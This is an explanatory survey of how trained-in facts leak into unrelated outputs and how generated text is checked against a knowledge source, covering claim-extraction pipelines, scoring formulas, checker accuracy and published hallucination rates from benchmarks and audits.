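Training can also make a model use a fact where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. They measured this leakage, which they call priming, by comparing a word's probability in unrelated sentences before and after training:

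priming score = average of (probability after / probability before)

If training on Lind's biography raised the chance of "Tartu" as another scientist's employer from 0.1% to 2%, the ratio for that sentence would be 20. Showing the model a text three times was enough to produce a clear effect. Leakage was strongest when the key word was surprising, and very little occurred if the model had already given the word a probability above about 1 in 1,000 in the training text. An unexpected employer is therefore more likely to spread to other people than an expected one. The link between surprise and leakage was much weaker when the text was in the prompt.

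Two remedies reduced priming while still letting the model learn the text. Rewriting a text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually cut the typical priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes cut the score by 96% in PaLM-2. Sun and colleagues couldn't explain why priming happens. It increased as the model memorized the text in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

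Facts trained in through synthetic documents can also show up where they aren't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false trial results for the ALS drug Relyvrio, then asked it for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The model put the drug and its false results into the story. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each document with a fixed marker made this rarer. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the non-existent Ondari River. Their own model, trained on thousands of facts in tags, kept most of this ability.

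Training facts into a model's weights can make it worse at using facts in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts with varied examples, then gave it other invented facts in the prompt. After the training, its strict score on questions that required using the prompt facts fell from 83% to 74%, and its average on a small set of unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%.

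## How is a generated text checked against a knowledge source?

A model can misstate a fact from either its prompt or its weights, so the generated text needs checking against the knowledge source. The usual procedure splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, finds relevant evidence, checks whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score.

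Suppose a model reads Lind's record and writes: "Marta Lind is a hydrologist at Uppsala University. She was born in Lund in 1974. In 2016 she won a prize." A checker might produce this list:

| Claim | The record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind is a hydrologist | Hydrologist | Supported |
| Marta Lind works at Uppsala University | University of Tartu | Contradicted |
| Marta Lind was born in Lund | Lund | Supported |
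| Marta Lind was born in 1974 | 1974 | Supported |
| Marta Lind won a prize in 2016 | Prize, 2016 | Supported |

### Splitting the text into claims

Whole sentences are too coarse to check as single units, because a sentence can be partly correct. The first one here gives the right occupation but the wrong employer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split texts into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each.

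Deciding where to stop splitting is hard. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state but also implies that California exists. Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so they inflate the score. If a program also extracted "Marta Lind is a person" and "Marta Lind has an employer", six of seven claims would be supported instead of four of five, and the score would rise from 80% to 86% with no change to the text.

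SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, produced four overlapping claims about a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) use this example in *VERISCORE* to explain why their program, VeriScore, extracts only claims worth verifying and skips opinions, advice and fiction.

Metropolitansky and Larson used four programs, all running on GPT-4o, to split answers from Microsoft Copilot into claims. VeriScore extracted the fewest claims, 7,420, and captured only 56% of the verifiable information. DnD extracted the most, 27,717, and captured 92%, but 11% of its claims didn't follow from the text. The researchers' own program, Claimify, captured 88%, and only 1% of its claims didn't follow from the text.

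The choice of unit can change a score substantially. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) describes a summary that scores 1/5 with FActScore's units but 7/12 when the checker tests each link between a verb and one of its participants, such as who died or where. Scores from different splitting programs therefore aren't comparable.

Splitting a sentence too finely can also remove a condition that a claim depends on. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. RefChecker, which writes claims as triples of subject, relation and object, produces "France, has population of, 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion in separate triples, so the population triple has no date.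 TriQua keeps that triple but attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It checks all three together but counts them separately, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3.

### Making each claim understandable on its own

The third claim in the table comes from "She was born in Lund". A search for that sentence is unlikely to find anything about Lind, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) gives this as a reason to name the subject before searching. FActScore didn't replace pronouns, so it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". SAFE replaces them in a separate step. VeriScore replaces them while extracting the claims, and gives the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after.

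The program can replace a pronoun with the wrong name. Suppose the text says "Marta Lind shares an office with Anna Berg. She was born in Lund." If the program takes "she" to mean Berg, and Berg's record gives Malmö as her birthplace, it will report an error even if Lind was born in Lund. It could also approve a false statement about Lind because the statement is true of Berg. Later steps can't catch either mistake, because the verdict is correct for the rewritten claim.

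To avoid such mistakes, Claimify discards a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. The whole sentence then goes unchecked, even if parts of it are clear. When Claimify adds context, it puts it in brackets so that readers can see what it inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

A claim can also be clear but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, who supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim leaves out electric vehicles, a search might find him opposing healthcare regulations, and the checker would wrongly reject the claim. To measure how often missing context affects the verdict, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible and searched for evidence for both. With Google Search, the two versions received different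 verdicts in about 12% to 13% of cases for each of the four programs. Some of these differences may come from the search results rather than the missing context.

A language model may also correct an error while extracting a claim, for example by writing "Tartu" where the text says "Uppsala". The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it seems implausible or contradictory. The method also extracts at most ten claims per answer, which may leave much of a long answer unchecked.

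With a good prompt, current models make few mistakes when extracting claims from a text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims. One misrepresented the original text, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text.

### Finding the evidence and reaching a verdict

A checker can read the whole of Lind's record, but it has to search an encyclopedia or the web, and a true claim can look unsupported if the search fails. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore sends each claim to Google and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. In *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani tested a system that reads only the first page Google returns. They conclude that outside evidence generally helps, but that the quality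 of the search critically affects the result.

The checker also needs to read the right amount at once. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), reading everything in one pass can hide subtle contradictions, while reading only small pieces can miss evidence elsewhere. A common solution is to score the claim against each piece of the source and keep the highest score:

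support for a claim = highest support from any single piece

*MiniCheck* (2024) does this with documents, and *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov et al., 2026) does it with sections of a long document. The rule works for Lind's employer, which a single line can confirm, but fails for "Lind works in Estonia" if one page names her university and another gives the university's location. It can also accept outdated facts, since one old page listing a former employer is enough, even if a newer page contradicts it.

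VeriScore is stricter and counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. A claim is contradicted if a result contradicts at least one part. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or if the results disagree about a part.

### Turning the verdicts into a score

FActScore is the share of claims that the source supports, which is a form of precision. For the paragraph about Lind,

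precision = supported claims / all claims = 4/5 = 0.8

A model's overall score is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong employer lowers an answer's score as much as a wrong birthplace. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They checked biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there.

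Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. If the model had written only "Marta Lind is a hydrologist", it would have scored 1.0. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting how often a model refuses and how many facts it gives. SAFE instead adds recall to the score, using a number K of supported facts that a complete answer should contain:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

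F1@K then combines precision and recall in the same way as the ordinary F1 score.

If K = 8, the paragraph's recall is 4/8 = 0.5, and

F1@8 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

The one-sentence answer has a recall of 1/8 and scores only 0.22.

Bang and colleagues describe a similar case from SAFE's benchmark. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested (92.8%), but its F1 at K = 64 was 73.5% because it gave fewer facts. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 95.0% at K = 64 and 66.4% at K = 178, so the choice of K can matter as much as the choice of model.

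Nobody has a fully convincing way to choose K. SAFE bases it on the length of answer that people prefer. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the answers it compares, so a model's score depends partly on the other models' answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the count of supported claims instead. Liu and colleagues leave out recall for much the same reason and report only precision.

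A small change to the formula can also reward a model for adding a false claim to a short answer. The recall formula printed in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts all claims in the numerator, including unsupported ones. With K = 8, the four correct claims about Lind would score 0.67 on their own, and adding the false employer would raise the score to 0.70. Under SAFE's formula, the same error lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.62.

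### From human annotators to a single model call

In the first FActScore evaluations, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems. This cost about $4 per text because each text contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Min and colleagues then automated the process and used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 with human annotators. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split each text into facts, a search found passages in Wikipedia, and a language model judged each fact true or false. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

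SAFE extended the approach beyond Wikipedia by using Google Search, but added steps for rewriting claims and judging their relevance. Song and colleagues estimate that processing 100 claims one after another takes 35 minutes with GPT-4. They also found that the relevance step sometimes removes claims that should be checked. VeriScore omits both steps, and human raters preferred its extracted claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

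VeriScore is still used, for example with GPT-5 as the underlying model in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), but it is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that checking a typical answer, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, requires 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to verify them. This takes about 100 seconds.

A faster version of VeriScore searches for evidence on each sentence of the answer, then gives the answer and all the results to one model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single call. The whole process is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. GPT-4o did this task poorly when given only instructions and examples, so the faster version uses Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on VeriScore's output. Its scores correlate strongly with VeriScore's (0.80), but a model trained on a checker's output will probably learn some of the checker's mistakes.

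Enoki, from September 2026, speeds up splitting. It can extract triples with a large language model, or about a hundred times as fast with either a smaller trained network or a set of 35 grammar rules. A small model then checks each triple. Enoki also builds up detailed claims in steps to find the exact words that are unsupported. For example, if a mushroom grows in "China" according to the source but in "northern China" according to the answer, Enoki first checks "China", which passes, and then "northern China", which fails, so it marks only "northern" as unsupported.

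Other recent detectors mark the incorrect words directly, without listing claims. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model to do this for answers based on documents, code or the output of software tools. Answers from coding agents are the hardest to check, partly because they often contain code that appears in no source.

### Entailment models and generated questions

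An entailment model estimates whether a source supports a statement. Enoki uses one as its final step, but such a model can also check whole sentences. MiniCheck does this with 770 million parameters, at about 1/400 of GPT-4's cost.

MiniCheck's training examples require it to combine information. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Removing one sentence usually left the claim unsupported. This prepares the model for cases like the paper's example sentence, which says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one, so the sentence is only partly supported.

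Checking whole sentences takes much less work than checking separate facts. Comparing a biography of 26 to 41 facts with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks fact by fact, but only 30 to 50 sentence by sentence. However, checking sentences gives less detail, because the checker would reject Lind's first sentence without showing whether the occupation or the employer was wrong. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether splitting sentences into smaller claims makes verdicts more accurate, and suggests that it helps only if each small claim has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict.

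Another approach is to turn the text into questions. In QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced, one model writes up to 20 questions about a summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average similarity of the two answers:

QAGS = average over questions of F1(answer from source, answer from text)

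In one example, a summary of a rugby match said that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answered "Joel Moon" from the article and "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary, and this mismatch exposed the error.

This method is good at finding swapped names, and the pairs of answers show the reader what went wrong. It misses any error that no question covers. It also measures similarity by word overlap, which has the same weakness here as in the tests on appositives. "University of Tartu" and "Uppsala University" share a word, so the wrong employer still scores 0.4 out of 1.

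### Matching triples in a database

If the source is a database, a program can turn the claim into a triple, such as "Marta Lind, employer, Uppsala University", and look up her employer. The lookup is exact and takes almost no computation. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* compared philosophers' profiles with Wikidata and DBpedia this way.

Translating text into a triple is harder. The program has to interpret "teaches at" and "is based at" as phrases that can both describe an employer, and match "Tartu Ülikool" to the University of Tartu. It also needs dates, because without them it would confirm the claim that Kenneth Clarke is still Home Secretary. Wikidata can store dates as qualifiers, which gave Liu and colleagues the idea for TriQua. Many statements, such as why a law failed, also don't fit naturally into a triple.

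### Language models as judges

A general language model can be given the source and a generated sentence and asked whether the source supports the sentence. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) also have this judge explain each verdict, which helps a human reader decide whether to trust it. To train a judge without human labels, they had a model write faithful summaries and ones with deliberate errors. The judge then assessed each sentence, and they fine-tuned it on the explanations that led to the expected verdict. They acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong, because a summary meant to be faithful can contain an unintended error.

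Judges handle paraphrase and simple inference better than word comparison does, but large ones are expensive to run on every sentence. They can also draw on their own parametric knowledge. Ceccarelli and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to do this if the retrieved text is empty or unhelpful. This is sensible for finding false statements, but the judge could then approve an answer that the source doesn't support.

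### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

The last method doesn't ask whether the source supports a sentence. It measures how much more likely the sentence becomes when a language model can read the source. Researchers had already scored whole summaries and answers this way, and Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied the idea to single sentences:

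gap = average over tokens of [ln p(token, with source) − ln p(token, without source)]

If Lind's record raises the probability of "Tartu" from 2% to 75%, that token's gap (the change in its natural log probability) is 3.6. If the record lowers the probability of "Uppsala" from 25% to 20%, the gap is −0.2. The method flags sentences whose tokens have a low average gap.

The check needs no training and only two passes through a model, which doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text. It can therefore be used where detectors that read internal states can't, such as with a closed commercial model. Removing passages one at a time also shows which one a sentence seems to depend on. The version that needs the least computation, with a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, used about 1/47 as much as a 14-billion-parameter judge. But MiniCheck used less than twice as much as that version and was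 more accurate in Bouke's main test, so the saving matters mostly when no suitable trained checker is available.

The method measures how much a sentence depends on the source, not whether the source supports it. If the record said that Tartu is in Estonia, a model that had learned this in training would assign the sentence a high probability with or without the record, and the checker might flag a supported claim. A false sentence can pass if it fits the source's topic, because including the source makes words related to that topic more likely. For example, a record about a hydrologist might make an invented prize for river research more probable.

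### Calculations and facts the source doesn't contain

Nearly all of these methods have trouble with claims that must be calculated from the source. Suppose the text says that Lind won her prize at 42, but the dates in her record show only that she was 41 or 42. Strictly, the record doesn't support "42", but it supports "41 or 42" and contradicts "45". QAGS can't reach these verdicts because it looks for an answer that appears word for word in the source. A database lookup finds no field for her age at the time. An entailment model or a judge could get it right, but only by subtracting the years and accounting for whether her birthday had passed. Ordinary code can calculate the range reliably, though somebody has to write a rule for each kind of calculation.

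A claim can also be true but missing from the source, like Lind's doctorate in Oslo. Many systems give such a claim the same label as a false one. Song and colleagues originally separated the two. Of 320 claims that people checked against search results, 144 weren't supported, but the results contradicted only nine of those. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore now labels both groups "unsupported". MiniCheck and Enoki also combine them. A text can therefore score low on any of these systems without containing many false statements.

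A claim marked as unsupported may still be true if the source has gaps. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search service Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven would probably have appeared in Wikipedia if they were true. One of these was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentioned. Its absence is reasonable evidence against the claim, but Wikipedia's cast lists are not always complete. Three other claims were annotation errors, typically because the annotator had missed a fact that wasn't on the person's own page. For instance, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* appeared only on the newspaper's page.

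How strongly a missing entry counts against a claim depends on the type of fact. A company's payroll should list every employee, so a missing name is strong evidence that someone doesn't work there, but a list of a scientist's prizes is rarely complete. It also depends on whether the fact can have several values. A person has only one birthplace, so any other birthplace contradicts Lind's record. She can hold several posts, though, so if the database doesn't claim to list them all, "Uppsala University" should be judged as not covered by the record.

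The final score depends on how such claims are counted. If the paragraph about Lind also mentioned her doctorate in Oslo, counting that claim as an error would lower precision from 0.8 to 4/6, or 0.67. Becker and colleagues instead leave out claims that their checker labels "not known", which would keep the score at 0.8. That is fairer when the claim is true, but a model then loses no points for adding details that the source doesn't cover. Reporting the counts separately (four claims supported, one contradicted and one not covered) avoids both problems but doesn't give a single number for ranking models.

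## How often do current systems get supplied facts wrong, and how reliable are the figures?

Published error rates for supplied facts range from under 1% to well over half. The tests behind them differ in the systems they cover, the tasks they set and the way they check for errors. Most large tests now use a language model or a smaller trained model to check the output instead of human readers, so their error rates are reliable only to the extent that the model's judgments agree with people's.

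### How well do checkers agree with people?

RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied text. Two people read each answer and marked the words that the text didn't support. They agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but their agreement on the exact words was only 78.8%, so no checker can be expected to match labels like these perfectly.

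LLM-AggreFact, which appeared with MiniCheck in 2024, pools claims from ten earlier datasets, each with its own annotators and instructions. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones in many of these datasets, so it scores checkers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. MiniCheck and GPT-4 both scored about 75%, and the best later checkers about 77%.

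FaithBench is harder by design because it contains only summaries on which popular checkers disagreed. Even the best checkers got only about half of these difficult cases right, though this result is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary text. The annotators could also label an unsupported passage "benign" if a reader would accept it, or "questionable" if it was unclear whether it was an error, so they didn't have to force such cases into one of two labels.

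Longer sources don't seem to have made the problem easier. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested popular detectors on a 2026 benchmark with very long source texts, and they still scored far below the maximum. An ordinary language model used as a judge did about as well as the specialised detectors.

Checkers do much better when the facts are simple and the reference is complete. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models about its author's life, then tested how well language models could find the errors the author had already identified. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93, but few checkers have such a reliable reference.

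Bouke compared several kinds of checker on the same sentences. The scores below show how well each one ranks unsupported sentences above supported ones, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Probability features plus a small classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
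| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge was best on all three datasets. The training-free method was good enough to choose which sentences a person should read first, and Bouke recommends using it for that. Adding the training-free method's signals to the weaker checkers raised their RAGTruth scores by 0.03 to 0.07, but it didn't help the judge or the best version of MiniCheck.

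Every checker did worst on RAGBench. For the training-free method, this is partly because a model can often answer a short factual question from memory. Bouke also cut every source off at 1,800 tokens, which affected about a quarter of the RAGBench cases and may have removed the evidence in some of them.

To produce an error rate, a checker that ranks sentences also needs a threshold for calling a sentence unsupported, and mistakes at that threshold can add up quickly.

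### What checker errors do to a reported rate

Suppose a system writes 10,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 400 of the 500 unsupported claims and 475 of the 9,500 supported ones. The reported rate is 8.75% when the true rate is 5%, and 54% of the flags are wrong.

In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

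r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where the same problem arises. In the example, the formula gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

Estimating s and f requires human labels, and when errors are rare, the estimated true rate is very sensitive to f, the checker's false-flag rate. If f were 3%, the same reported 8.75% would mean a true rate of 7.5%, and if f were 8%, it would mean a true rate of 1%. Measuring a false-flag rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labelled supported claims, far more than most validation samples contain.

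At the accuracy typical of LLM-AggreFact, a checker's errors severely distort the measured rate of unsupported claims. A checker that caught 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 25% of supported ones would have a balanced accuracy of 75%. If 5% of claims were actually unsupported, it would flag 27.5% of all claims, and about six in seven of those flags would be wrong.

The correction also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. This may well be false, since the checker probably flags more correct claims by mistake when a model paraphrases freely than when it copies the source. Even a perfect correction would fix only the average, so an editor still wouldn't know which of the 875 flagged claims to change.

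### Tests on supplied documents

Google's FACTS Grounding test gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the document can answer, such as summarising a medical study. The model is told to use only the document. In the current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One such claim without support is enough for an answer to fail, and an answer also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. The final score is the average of the two judges' verdicts on whole answers.

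In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o4-mini 29.3%. Doroshenko reports that by March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor on this test but much higher on two companion tests of factual accuracy, one that required answering from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) and one that allowed a search tool (83.8% against 63.9%). Webb saw the same pattern in Google's AI Overviews, where correct answers became more common but fully supported ones became less common.

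Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human labels on 320 answers. Their precision and recall figures imply that people had accepted 252 of these and rejected 68, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge and prompt | Unsupported answers caught, of 68 | Supported answers wrongly rejected, of 252 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
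| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |

A judge that accepted every answer would be right 78.8% of the time, more often than either judge now in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the table because it accepted nearly every answer, including 58 of the 68 unsupported ones. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by a measure that weights supported and unsupported answers equally.

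The three models at the bottom of the table were the judges in the first version of the test. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which lists scores from that version, gives 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the new version they scored 74.2% and 69.9%. The documents and requests are the same, so the apparent error rate of both models roughly doubled mainly because the judges changed. (The preview may also have differed a little from the released model.)

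Applying the correction to the new scores shows that their absolute values mean little. On average, the two current judges catch 58% of unsupported answers and wrongly reject 22% of supported ones, so a perfect model would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported failure rate of 25.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 31.0% to about 25%. But o4-mini's 70.7% would become 135%, which is impossible. Either the judges make different mistakes with different models, or many of o4-mini's answers failed because they didn't address the request. The published margins of error, about two points, account only for the number of test questions.

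The scores may also favour some companies' models over others. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own outputs, but one judge comes from Google and the other from OpenAI. The first version had a Claude judge, but the current one doesn't, and it is not known whether this lowered Claude's scores.

### The Vectara leaderboard

The software company Vectara asks models to summarise articles using only the information in them. Its own checker, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Like FACTS Grounding, this measures support per answer, but the cutoff makes it less clear how much unsupported material a passing summary can contain.

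On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, the best models had hallucination rates near 1%, too close together to distinguish the models well. Vectara then replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them 32,000 tokens long and many on technical subjects. Rates rose sharply, and the lowest was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%.

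It is odd that such capable models rank behind a small one. They may infer more from the article, which the prompt forbids ("Do not infer"), and HHEM's rejections would then be correct where the article doesn't support the conclusions. Or their writing style may cause HHEM to misclassify their output. Comparing human labels for both kinds of model would help determine which explanation is right.

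Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces a second system, FaithJudge, to address the limitations of existing detectors. FaithJudge gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other responses to the same source, then asks it to judge a new response. This approach considerably improved agreement with human judgments. The method needs human labels for each source, so it suits a fixed test better than a live product.

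### What happens in deployed systems?

Reports in November 2026 that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support come from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. They had the language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages:

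| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or one in nine claims. This figure measures support, and some of the unmentioned claims may be true, so it doesn't show that one in nine claims in AI Overviews is false.

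The same data show a higher error rate when counted per answer, with 58.1% of the overviews containing at least one unsupported claim. Overviews averaged about 13 claims. If errors were independent, only about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported, but 41.9% were, so the errors evidently cluster in some overviews. In 64 overviews, none of the claims were supported.

This largely reconciles the study with Webb's much more alarming headline that half of AI Overviews were untrustworthy, since Webb counted answers rather than claims. Webb found 39% of overviews both correct and fully supported, close to the 41.9% in this study. The two studies used different questions and checkers, so the match is partly luck, but they describe a similar amount of unsupported text.

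The 11.0% rate could be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them. For searches about climate, which were mostly about the weather, only 48% of claims appeared to be supported.

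The rate could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with all 60 that marked a claim as unsupported, which is good evidence that Grok rarely flags supported claims by mistake. But only 20 of the 100 were "clearly supported", the verdict for nearly 83,000 claims. Even if all 20 were correct, more than 10% of all "clearly supported" verdicts could still be wrong. If 5% of those claims were really unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%. Grok also left out about one in six facts when splitting overviews into claims, and nobody knows how often those were supported.

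Trending searches aren't typical either, and more than a third of the overviews were about sport. Health had the best results, with 94.8% of claims supported, but that figure is based on only 74 overviews.

An audit of OpenAI's business recommendations also produced a figure of one in nine, but this one is the share of businesses with at least one false claim. Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, reports that the company Empirank checked 182 recommended businesses and found 24 incorrect claims. Another 479 claims remained unconfirmed, and if 5% of those were false, the number of false claims would double.

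Audits of news, legal and medical answers have used still other definitions:

- **News.** In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, including poor sourcing and missing context, but major inaccuracies in only 20%.
- **Law.** Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 and reported hallucination in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the product. An answer counted if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so the rate mixes truth and support.
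- **Medicine.** Kevin Wu and colleagues checked medical answers against the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

These audits are older than the AI Overviews study, and the products have changed since. It is also easy to confuse the units when citing such figures. The medical audit found that 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported. Xu and colleagues cite a matching range from earlier research as a share of statements, which would be far worse.

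### Why do the figures differ so widely?

Putting several of the results side by side makes the differences easier to see:

| Source and system | What counts as an error | Support or truth | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochelka and colleagues, large open models | A wrong or added name, place or other entity | Support | Text | Under 1% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, three RAG products | A wrong answer | Truth | Question answered | 2–3% |
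| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | A claim without support in the cited pages | Support | Claim | 11.0% |
| Vectara, Gemini 3 Pro | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Support | Summary | 13.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Any unsupported claim, or failure to address the request | Support | Answer | 31.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | At least one unsupported claim | Support | Answer | 58.1% |

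Differences in task difficulty explain much of the gap between the first row and the others. Kochelka and colleagues' models only had to restate a few facts. A model in the FACTS test has to find the relevant information in a long document and explain it at length, and Google's system also has to choose which web pages to read.

It matters nearly as much whether hallucinations are counted by answer or by sentence. Bouke chose a RAGTruth sample so that half of the answers contained a hallucination, but only 13% of the sentences did. The sentence rate is more useful for estimating how many sentences need fixing, while the answer rate is more relevant to a company that publishes answers without review.

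But Gemini 3 Pro's rates of 13.6% on Vectara and 31.0% on FACTS both measure support per answer. Some of the difference must come from the tasks, since Vectara tests short summaries and FACTS tests fuller answers. The judges are probably another cause, because the FACTS judges wrongly rejected more than a fifth of the supported answers in their validation sample.

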